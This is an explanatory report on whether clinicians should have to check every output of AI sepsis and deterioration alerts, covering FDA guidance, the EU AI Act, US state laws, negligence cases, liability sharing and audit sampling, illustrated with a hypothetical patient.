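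Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from equipment that measures the body.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
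- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who the software is for and which data it needs, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also give facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data, with the most relevant information first. For Mrs Adler, the output would show which readings produced her score and that her white-cell count was eight hours old.

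In one of the FDA's examples, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time, but the tool does not adequately disclose its inputs or the variables that most influenced its suggestions. It therefore fails the fourth criterion and is a device.

The FDA also does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. It links this to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because people cannot adequately consider other information. Its source for this claim is a 2004 conference paper. More recent evidence, such as the tumour-cell experiment, is less clear, but the FDA's concern about too little time for review would apply even if time pressure had no effect on bias.

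### Where early-warning software falls

The FDA gives sepsis alerts as an example of a device. Several of its other examples show where it draws the line:

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for sepsis or stroke, based on the patient's data | Device | Gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision |
| Alert for deterioration, based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device | The same reasons, and it analyses a pattern |
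| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Time-critical |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from blood pressure, smoking and similar data | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | Only one output is clinically appropriate, and it meets the other criteria |
| Warning about a drug interaction or allergy | Not a device if it meets the fourth criterion | Matches the patient's data to established references |

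Two alerts on a doctor's screen can therefore differ in legal status. The warning that a new drug interacts with one of Mrs Adler's tablets may be exempt, while the sepsis alert is a device.

The position is less clear for general deterioration scores. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an FDA town hall held in March, an official explained that an alert is not automatically a device and that use in acute care does not settle whether it is one. A prediction of harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion. A developer might argue that a list of moderate-risk patients, which a doctor reads on the morning round, leaves enough time for review. That argument would be much harder to make for a notification that sends a rapid-response team to the bedside.

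The FDA also considers how often measurements are taken. It treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs taken at separate visits. A hospital that moves patients onto wearable monitors could therefore change how the FDA classifies software that analyses the readings.

The FDA says that software that uses a language model can meet the fourth criterion if it lets the professional review the basis of its recommendations. But adding a language model to a sepsis alert, as San Diego did with COMPOSER-LLM, would not make the decision less urgent.

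### Why the exemption puts no duty on clinicians

The criteria classify software by what its maker intends it to do. A doctor who accepts a recommendation from exempt software in two seconds, without reading the reasons, has not broken this law, and one doctor's habit does not turn exempt software into a device.

The obligations fall on the manufacturer. If its product is a device, it has to meet the applicable device requirements, which can include getting FDA clearance before selling it. The FDA's guidance is not binding, so a company can take a different approach if it satisfies the statute.

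The exemption also does not require evidence that clinicians actually review recommendations. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review them. When asked at the town hall what kind of test would be suitable, the FDA had no specific recommendation, but it may request test results if it doubts that a product qualifies. A display could therefore meet the criterion even if busy staff rarely read it. Reading the reasons for a recommendation also doesn't always help staff find an error.

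Sepsis software does not qualify for the exemption, so its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. Clearance, which TREWS now has, gives a hospital some assurance about how well a system performs in general, but Mrs Adler's doctor still has to decide whether she has sepsis.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns separate duties to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. For an early-warning system, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer a hospital, though a hospital that builds its own model can be both.

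The Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Device law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so sepsis and deterioration alerts would generally count as high-risk. The Act also lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, which could cover some emergency department software.

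Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
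- stop the system safely

This article would require the provider of Mrs Adler's alert to give her doctor a way to dismiss it and enough information to interpret a score of 67. It does not require the doctor to open Mrs Adler's chart before responding.

Article 14 requires people to verify individual outputs only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act contains no equivalent rule for medical alerts.

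Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys the system must use it according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

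The Act doesn't define "support", but the term could reasonably include time. A hospital that gave a nurse far more checks than she had time for, as in the earlier example of the rapid-response nurse, would struggle to show that it had supported her.

Providers and deployers who breach these duties can face fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital in some countries may pay nothing. A nurse who answers alerts as a hospital employee is not normally a deployer.

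These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most ward alert systems would therefore have until August 2028. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are largely exempt until their developers significantly change the design, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

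The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply directly to ward alerts. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising medical device law to remove medical devices from the products to which those requirements apply directly. If legislators adopt the proposal, the oversight rules for most hospital alert software would depend on later device legislation.

### State laws that require clinicians to review AI

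US states have begun to put duties on clinicians themselves. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare by May 2026, and many states have passed their own laws. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, has one of the widest review requirements.

The Texas law applies to anyone licensed, certified or otherwise authorised to provide healthcare in the state, including nurses. They may use AI for diagnostic purposes, such as recommending a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record, on three conditions. They must act within the scope of their licence, no other law may prohibit the use, and they must review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI for this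 purpose.

The Act defines neither "artificial intelligence" nor a record created with it. A progress note that a language model drafts is plainly such a record. A sepsis alert is harder to classify. If the software saves the alert and its supporting data in the patient's chart, a regulator could call that a record. If the alert disappears when the nurse presses a button, it fits the term less well. The Act also leaves unclear whether a nurse who receives an alert she didn't request is using AI for diagnostic purposes.

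Texas lawmakers narrowed the duty as the bill progressed. The introduced version covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to review all information from the AI and ensure that it was accurate for the patient before entering it in the record. According to a House analysis, a later draft required them to review all records created with AI to ensure that the data were accurate and properly managed. A House amendment then replaced the accuracy requirement with a reference to the medical board's standards and allowed practitioners to use AI only if they did the review.

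The original version would have clearly imposed a duty to verify and set a deadline for doing so. The final law has no explicit accuracy test and does not say when the review must happen. It also covers only records, so a doctor could comply by reviewing every record about Mrs Adler without going to her bedside.

Breaking the law can be penalised even if no patient is harmed. State regulators must investigate credible allegations. They can discipline a practitioner or organisation after three or more violations, and the penalty can include loss of a licence. The state attorney general can seek a court order or a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one. The maximum rises to $250,000 for someone who knowingly or intentionally uses protected health information for financial gain.

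Most of the newer state review laws concern therapy. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) describes these requirements:

| State | Who must review | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado and Maine | Licensed professionals who provide therapy | Review treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations that AI generates, and take responsibility for AI-assisted output |
| Vermont | Mental health professionals | Review and approve any mental health services when they use AI tools |
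| Texas | Licensed behaviour analysts | Personally verify that AI-assisted treatment material is accurate and evidence-based, and record this in the client's file |

Texas's requirement for behaviour analysts is a full duty to verify, because it specifies who checks, what they check for and how they prove they checked. None of these therapy rules would cover a nurse who receives a sepsis alert on a medical ward.

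According to the California Legislature's digest, AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and medical practices, as employers, to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still use independent judgement when decision support informs their care. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version that would have required medical facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output.

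Under the bill's earlier version, one antibiotic order based only on an alert could have put a hospital in breach, whereas under the final version the hospital could point to the steps it had taken, such as letting nurses override alerts without permission. The California Nurses Association's sponsorship of the bill, reported in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), suggests that nurses wanted protection from pressure to follow software. A nurse who is free to disagree with an alert may still lack time to examine the patient, although a regulator could decide that reasonable steps include having enough staff.

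A related California bill, AB 2575, would require facilities to make certain disclosures to people who use decision support. In the version summarised in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2575* (2026), these include a notice that workers who provide direct care may override the tool when their judgement or the standard of care requires it.

### What professional bodies expect

Professional guidance applies more directly to the doctor using the system. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. It states that doctors are responsible for how they use AI and should apply their own judgement to its output. Under the guidance, doctors should be prepared to explain why they followed a recommendation and should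 document their reason if they depart from one.

In Mrs Adler's case, the alert alone would not be an adequate reason for giving her a large volume of fluid, but her fever, low blood pressure and cough might be. The federation does not prescribe a procedure or time limit for checking. It cannot discipline doctors itself, but state boards can, and they may refer to its guidance when they judge a doctor's conduct.

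Under the guidance, disagreeing with the software involves more paperwork than agreeing with it, which could encourage busy doctors to accept doubtful recommendations.

In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) sets standards for doctors. Its *Good medical practice* (2024) sets no special procedure for early-warning alerts, but its general duties apply to them. Doctors must assess a patient's condition adequately and examine the patient where necessary. They may prescribe only when they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that the treatment meets the patient's needs. A doctor who ordered antibiotics without looking at Mrs Adler's chart would have trouble meeting that standard, whether the suggestion came from software or a colleague. For serious failures, the GMC can refer a doctor to a tribunal, which can suspend them or remove them from the register.

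The Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Code* similarly requires nurses to accurately identify signs of worsening health and to refer the patient promptly when someone else needs to act. This duty applies even when no alert appears, so a low score would not excuse a nurse who could see that a patient was getting worse.

For a total of five or more on NEWS2, Britain's early-warning score, the Royal College of Physicians recommends that the nurse immediately inform the medical team and request an urgent assessment by someone competent to care for acutely ill patients. Mrs Adler's score of five would therefore lead to an assessment even if the nurse thought the walk explained the score. This clinical guidance carries no penalty of its own, but regulators and courts can use it as evidence of what good care requires.

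### How negligence law would judge a wrong response

Patients harmed by careless treatment can claim compensation in negligence. They have to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused the harm. A clinician who never checks alerts is therefore not liable in negligence if no patient is harmed as a result, although a regulator could still act.

In the United States, the standard of care is broadly what a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have done in similar circumstances. Details vary by state, and expert witnesses usually explain the standard to the court. In England, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) protects a doctor who followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Under *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a court can reject that opinion if it has no logical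 basis.

Suppose Mrs Adler's doctor follows a wrong alert and gives her the large volume of fluid. She has no infection, and her lungs fill up. Her lawyers would point out that her chart recorded heart failure, a recent walk and an X-ray with no pneumonia. An expert would probably testify that a careful doctor would have checked at least for heart failure before ordering so much fluid. The doctor could not defend himself simply by saying that the system recommended it.

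The answer could be different if she had looked seriously ill. A careful doctor might start antibiotics for suspected sepsis before all the results are in, because a long delay could be dangerous. If tests later rule out infection, the alert was wrong but the decision may still have been reasonable. Courts are supposed to judge the decision by what the doctor knew or should have found out at the time.

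Now suppose the alert is right. The doctor reads about the walk, dismisses the alert and never sees the infected drip site. The court would consider whether a careful doctor would have examined the patient. In his favour, the walk plausibly explained her pulse, and most sepsis alerts are false. Against him, sepsis can kill, an examination takes only a few minutes, and heart failure makes a serious infection harder to survive. A hospital rule requiring a bedside assessment would strengthen her case, though breaking such a rule is not always negligent.

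A doctor who dismissed the alert unread would be in a weaker position. Even if everyone on the ward did the same, under *Bolam* he would need responsible experts to defend the habit, and under *Bolitho* their reasons would have to make sense. An expert could more easily defend ignoring an alert that had proved useless in local testing than one that was right for one patient in four.

Mrs Adler would also have to show that a proper response would have prevented the harm. In the 1960s case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, a hospital doctor failed to see a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The court found this negligent, but the hospital did not have to pay because the man would have died anyway. If Mrs Adler's alert came only minutes before she collapsed, her doctor's failure to respond might have made no difference. An alert ten hours earlier would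 make her case stronger. Some US states compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery, but English courts have generally refused to do so in medical cases.

As evidence, the electronic record could show when the alert appeared, when someone dismissed it and whether they opened the chart, but not how carefully they read it. A doctor who examined Mrs Adler, but whose only record of it was a button press, might struggle to prove that the examination took place.

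Courts can take workload into account. In *Mulholland v Medway NHS Foundation Trust* (2015), an English judge held that the court had to assess emergency department staff in the context of their work, which requires quick decisions under pressure. A nurse with several urgent patients might therefore be right to leave an alert waiting. Workload would be a weaker excuse if she had time to read the alert but dismissed it out of habit.

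### Claims against hospitals and developers

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, though many US doctors are independent contractors. It can also be liable for its own negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital after a young patient lost a leg. The court held that the jury could reasonably have found that the hospital had too few trained nurses at the bedside to recognise that the leg was deteriorating. A lawyer could make a similar argument about a hospital that switched on an alert without enough staff to answer it. The hospital's alert counts and staffing records could be used as evidence against it.

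Developers face claims over defective design or inadequate warnings. They may respond that a trained clinician made the final decision, and that the clinician's failure to override a wrong output caused the harm. California's AB 2575 would prevent developers and deployers from using that argument to avoid liability, according to Manatt Health. Missouri's SB 1598 would have extended malpractice standards to clinicians who relied on AI negligently or too heavily. States had introduced about 20 AI liability bills by mid-2026, but none had passed when Manatt published its tracker.

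In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. EU countries will apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will then be able to claim against the maker of defective alert software without proving that the maker was careless, but will still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A single false alert would probably not be enough to show a defect, since even a good early-warning system produces many.

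No reported US or English judgment appears to address whether a clinician was negligent to follow or ignore an AI early-warning alert. The closest cases concern other software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a US federal appeals court allowed a claim against a health records company to continue over how its software handled a doctor's order for monitoring after surgery. The case concerned the design of an ordering screen, so it gives little guidance on how carefully a clinician should check a risk score. Hospitals and insurers also settle many claims privately, so disputes about alerts may have ended without a public ruling.

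## Whether a duty to check every output is realistic

Whether a duty to check every output is realistic depends partly on whether "output" means a risk score or an alert. The 500-bed hospital in the earlier examples produces 48,000 risk scores a day. Reading each one for a minute would occupy 33 people around the clock, so nobody could meet a duty to check every score. At the pandemic rate, the hospital sends 105 alerts a day. One dedicated reviewer on duty day and night could check those at ten minutes each, so a duty to check every alert is at least arithmetically possible. The harder question is whether the nurse or doctor who receives the alert should bear that duty personally.

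### The case for an individual duty

A clinician can find things at the bedside that never reach the model, such as Mrs Adler's inflamed forearm. Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 experts for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*. One of them, a developer of such software, warned that it lacks the context a doctor gets from meeting patients and asking them a few questions.

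This is a good reason for someone to examine her, but it doesn't quite support a duty to check outputs. A doctor could meet that duty by comparing the alert with the chart, and he would learn nothing about her arm.

The clinician is usually the last person who can stop a wrong treatment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which studies many outputs and changes the system. Retraining the model next month won't keep Mrs Adler from getting too much fluid this afternoon. This is a good argument for real-time checking by the clinician, provided they can recognise the error in time.

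Some doctors think human checking will eventually make care worse. Medical Economics reports on a *JAMA* essay arguing that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding people to correct its errors probably lowers performance. Early-warning systems don't meet that condition, because most of their alerts are false and a risk score doesn't specify a treatment. A hospital that removed the clinician would have to treat everyone the software flagged or nobody.

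A duty to check every output also makes someone answerable to the patient. Regulators can stop a careless doctor from practising, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that no comparable mechanism exists for software companies. That supports holding clinicians accountable for their own conduct, but also holding companies accountable.

Naming one responsible person may also help, since the Australian doctors paid less attention to alerts sent to a whole team. But it doesn't guarantee attention, because they often disregarded even alerts they felt personally liable for.

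### Time and the means to check

The rapid-response nurse with a quarter of her time free would need almost three times that much time to check every alert she receives. If a rule required her to check them all, she would break it on every shift, however hard she worked.

A commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment* sets four conditions for meaningful oversight: clinicians must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. A nurse may have the authority to dismiss an alert but lack the time to assess it first. Christopher Myers, a professor quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), warns that assistive AI could place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for this burden, and that giving them final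 responsibility does not reflect how modern medicine works.

More time for checking would not solve the whole problem. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against relying too heavily on human oversight to keep AI safe, because human vigilance is unreliable, and suggest ways to design systems that support it. AHRQ adds that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely makes errors, so more accurate alerts could make each check less effective.

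The objection about time is weaker when a hospital spreads the 105 alerts among its bedside nurses. A nurse who gets one alert a day can't reasonably say she never has time to look at it, although she may not have time when it arrives.

Where clinicians lack the time to check every output, an obvious reply is that the hospital should hire more staff and leave the duty as it is. National Nurses United, a US union, has taken the related position of strongly opposing efforts to present AI as a solution to nursing shortages, according to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

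A hospital could hire nurses to do the checks. Covering one reviewer's post day and night takes about five full-time nurses, who could do all 105 chart checks. If every alert instead required a 20-minute visit to the patient, the hospital would need two such posts, or about ten nurses. A large hospital could perhaps afford that, so the cost alone doesn't rule out the duty. But most of those visits would be for false alerts, and the nurses might prevent more harm by looking after patients on short-staffed wards.

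A duty to check every output falls on the nurse on shift, who can't hire anyone. If the checks require more staff, the hospital is obliged to provide them, and it would be unfair to penalise the nurse for missing checks that the hospital had made impossible.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense.

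One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators. The operators wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

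Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she argues that the public account left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant. Likewise, a doctor who overlooked Mrs Adler's heart failure would have made a mistake, even if the hospital had sent him more alerts than he could read.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to English law. A heat sink draws heat away from a machine, and they fear that clinicians will draw legal liability away from the companies and institutions behind an AI system. (Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared himself "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.)

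Their explanation is that a clinician is the easiest person to sue. To win a claim against the developer, a patient has to identify a defect in software that even experts may struggle to understand. Software supplied without hardware also appears to fall outside the English product liability regime. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer can afford to pay. If the doctor then tries to recover some of the money from the developer, the contract may prevent this.

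The hospital may pay the damages, but its liability rests on a finding that the clinician was negligent, and *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* notes that a lawsuit can harm a clinician personally and professionally even when somebody else pays. It also argues that developers have little incentive to correct faults that cost them nothing. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in serious incidents can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Clinicians can usually learn from such incidents, but that is harder when nobody can explain why the software was wrong.

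Dismissing an alert can feel riskier than accepting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump harmless when an AI tool has marked it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's result may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and facing liability if the tool is right. Clinicians also worry about warnings they had no chance to see. One clinician quoted in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* asked who would be liable if a flagged patient died while the clinician was off sick.

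Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a case in which staff lower in an organisation were blamed for an error involving software their superiors had chosen. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and said the software had not failed, although he had also admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have investigated properly, but senior officials had chosen to give them the software. When Wong and colleagues counted each alert over 12 hours, the newer Epic model's alerts were wrong about as often. Hospitals send such alerts as prompts for investigation, so the error rate alone doesn't make them improper, but it does make it harder for a hospital to blame only the doctor who believed one.

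These arguments justify sharing liability, but not removing it from clinicians altogether. A patient who could no longer sue the doctor and couldn't prove a defect in the software might receive no compensation. The claim that courts will treat clinicians unfairly over early-warning alerts is also still only a prediction.

### Why a recorded check may protect nobody

When a hospital can show that a clinician checked every alert, managers and patients may assume the system is safe. Green reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and argues that requiring human oversight creates this false sense of security, because overseers usually can't provide the protection policymakers expect. *Who's really in the loop?* makes the same criticism of healthcare, arguing that human oversight there is more symbolic than protective.

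The difference between compliance and protection is easiest to see in a formula:

Errors caught = wrong alerts × share checked × share of errors a check detects

In the Australian prescribing simulation, 54% of the students who opened the drug reference for a falsely flagged medicine avoided the error. The patients were invented, so the figure is used here only as an illustration. Suppose staff would accept 100 wrong alerts unless a check revealed the error, and each check has a 54% chance of doing so. Staff would catch about 16 of the errors if they checked 30% of the alerts, and about 54 if they checked them all.

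The detection rate could be lower. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the safety researcher Raj Ratwani describes a study in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-written message. The table shows how many of the 100 errors staff would catch at each rate.

| Share of alerts checked | Each check detects 54% of errors | Each check detects 25% of errors |
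|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 8 |
| 60% | 32 | 15 |
| 100% | 54 | 25 |

Even when staff check every alert, as in the bottom row, between 46 and 75 errors still reach patients. Staff who check 60% of alerts at the higher detection rate catch more errors than staff who check all of them at the lower rate. A manager who looked only at the log would wrongly rank the second group higher.

Requiring staff to check every alert can also lower the detection rate, because they may shorten each check to comply. If they go from checking 30% of alerts to checking all of them, and the detection rate falls from 54% to below about 16%, they catch fewer errors than before, and patients are less safe even though compliance has improved.

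The formula leaves out correct alerts that clinicians check and then wrongly dismiss. If 12% of alerts are correct, about 14 correct alerts come with every 100 wrong ones. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors said they would stop 29% of safe recommendations. At that rate, staff who checked every alert would dismiss about four of the 14 correct ones. If a wrong dismissal does ten times as much harm as a wrong acceptance, as in the earlier example, those four dismissals would cancel most of the benefit of catching 54 wrong alerts.

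Staff who would otherwise dismiss alerts unread would wrongly dismiss the 14 correct ones, so any check that rescues one of these is a gain. If they check 30% of alerts at random, they look at only about four of those 14 patients.

Green is more pessimistic than the medical evidence warrants. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, and that people often make results worse when they override algorithms. Many of his examples come from policing, the courts and experiments with members of the public. A doctor who examines Mrs Adler is making a diagnosis, as doctors are trained to do, and does not need to understand the model. Green also accepts that better methods might improve oversight, and suggests that people make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's answer. Doctors did this in the intensive-care simulation and rejected most of the dangerous advice. But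 *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring an independent assessment did not help physicians detect faults. The extreme doses in the simulation may explain the difference.

### Checking before high-risk treatment

A hospital could require clinicians to check risky actions instead of every alert. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by Price to give clinicians clear and limited roles, so that oversight doesn't interfere with their other work. In the longer term, he wants regulators to assess whether some systems can work safely without constant supervision.

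A limited role for early-warning alerts could mean that a nurse may repeat observations or send a blood test without investigating the alert, but a doctor must examine the patient before ordering a large volume of fluid. That rule would protect Mrs Adler, because a doctor would examine her before ordering the treatment most likely to harm her. It would need an exception for patients so ill that waiting for an examination is more dangerous than giving the fluid without one.

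The table compares the work involved at the 500-bed hospital if one alert in five leads somebody to propose a high-risk treatment and each examination or audit takes 20 minutes.

| Rule | Staff time per day | Help for a patient with a wrong alert |
|---|---|---|
| Check the chart after every alert | 17.5 hours | Yes, if the chart reveals the error |
| Examine the patient after every alert | 35 hours | Yes, if the examination reveals it |
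| Examine the patient before high-risk treatment | 7 hours | Only when somebody proposes that treatment |
| Audit 59 alerts a month | About 40 minutes | Very rarely |

This approach guards against wrongly accepting an alert, but its main weakness is that it does little to prevent staff from wrongly dismissing one. If a nurse clears a correct alert, nobody proposes a treatment or examines Mrs Adler's arm. The hospital could also treat dismissing a very high score as a high-risk action, particularly if doing so silences the alert for 12 hours, but each such addition brings back some of the checking work.

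Software could help with this kind of check. Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about AI that demands constant attention from clinicians, and preferred AI that checks clinicians' work for errors. For example, a system could warn a doctor who orders a large volume of fluid for a patient with heart failure. This would add another alert, and doctors override most drug alerts, but it would appear only when a doctor was about to do something dangerous.

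### A duty on hospitals to provide the time

Hospitals control the alert threshold, staffing and who receives each alert, so the law could require them to match the number of alerts to the time available for checking. Gaube and colleagues include available time and clear responsibilities among the organisational conditions for effective oversight, and the "support" that the EU AI Act requires could be read to include both.

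For example, a hospital could send a reviewer only enough alerts to fill half her checking time (a utilisation of 0.5). The rapid-response nurse has 15 minutes an hour for checks, so the hospital could send her about 18 alerts a day, and each would wait roughly 40 minutes on average. To send all 105 alerts for review, the hospital would have to find more reviewers or share the alerts among ward nurses.

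A hospital might comply by raising the threshold until almost no alerts remained, but more deteriorating patients would then go unflagged. It would therefore have to report missed deteriorations as well as utilisation, so that people didn't mistake a low number of alerts for safety. Even so, the hospital would be making the tradeoff openly and in advance, instead of leaving a tired nurse on a night shift to decide which alerts to skip.

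Green goes further and proposes that government agencies should have to show by experiment that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it, then submit the evidence for public approval. A hospital could do something similar by planting known errors in a simulated set of alerts and recording how many its staff caught at a normal pace. It could then use its own figure instead of the 54% taken from elsewhere.

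Making such a test compulsory could delay systems that help patients. The SCREEN trial found fewer deaths with a simple sepsis alert, but it did not show how well clinicians checked the alert. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a system that has reduced deaths in a good trial, and to require evidence of how well clinicians check a system when a hospital relies on that checking as its main protection against errors.

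### Auditing a random sample

Auditors examine a few alerts thoroughly after the event. Because most early-warning alerts are false, auditors should look for rarer and more informative problems, such as an alert that cites another patient's result or one that a clinician dismissed without a supporting examination.

Suppose 5% of alerts contain an error of the kind the auditor is looking for. The chance that one randomly chosen alert is free of it is 0.95, and the chance that 59 are all free of it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 0.05. An audit of 59 alerts therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Rarer errors need larger samples:

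| Share of alerts with the error | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor detected only 54% of them, the sample needed to detect a 5% error rate would grow from 59 to 110. Auditors should do better than that because they have more time and know what happened to the patient. However, knowing the outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

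A sample of 59 works well for detecting a problem but is too small to measure its rate precisely. If the auditor found three errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

An audit does little for the patients whose alerts it examines. The hospital sends about 3,150 alerts a month, and roughly 158 of them would contain the error. The auditor would expect to find three of these, perhaps weeks after the patients had gone home. The sample has about a 2% chance of including Mrs Adler's alert, and even then the audit would come too late to change her treatment.

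Future patients could benefit much more. If the three errors share a cause, such as a laboratory feed that attaches old results to new alerts, the hospital can correct it and prevent most of the next month's errors. A nurse who spots the same fault at the bedside protects only one patient unless she reports it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to find such faults, because they can monitor many cases at once.

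The audit sample has to be random rather than drawn from incident reports, which include only the errors that somebody noticed. It should also include patients who never set off an alert, so that the audit can find cases the model missed.

### What nurses' and doctors' organisations want

The American Nurses Association (2026) brought nursing leaders together in April 2026 to discuss AI. The risks in their consensus findings include unclear accountability and liability, extra mental work from badly implemented tools, and the erosion of judgement through overreliance. The leaders call for clear guardrails led by nurses. A senior official of the association told Becker's Hospital Review (*AI billing codes spotlight nursing's payment gap*) that AI must support nurses' professional judgement and never replace it.

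National Nurses United is more hostile to how hospitals have used AI so far. Mills Rodrigo reports that the union believes these systems produce false alarms and miss problems nurses would notice. The evidence on sepsis alerts clearly supports the complaint about false alarms. But the randomised trials in which alerts reduced deaths suggest that software can sometimes prompt care that staff would otherwise have given late or not at all.

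The American Medical Association also wants people to keep the final say. Its guidance keeps physicians central to care and describes AI as support for their judgement, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, argued in response to the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI that medicine also depends on human judgement and intuition.

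Professions that insist on making the final decision will find it hard to disclaim responsibility for it. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians should be much more comfortable accepting liability when they understand a decision and have real control over it, for example when software sets out the likely effects of each treatment and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. A *JAMA* summit report, described by Stanford Medicine (2025), also calls for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility throughout an AI tool's life.

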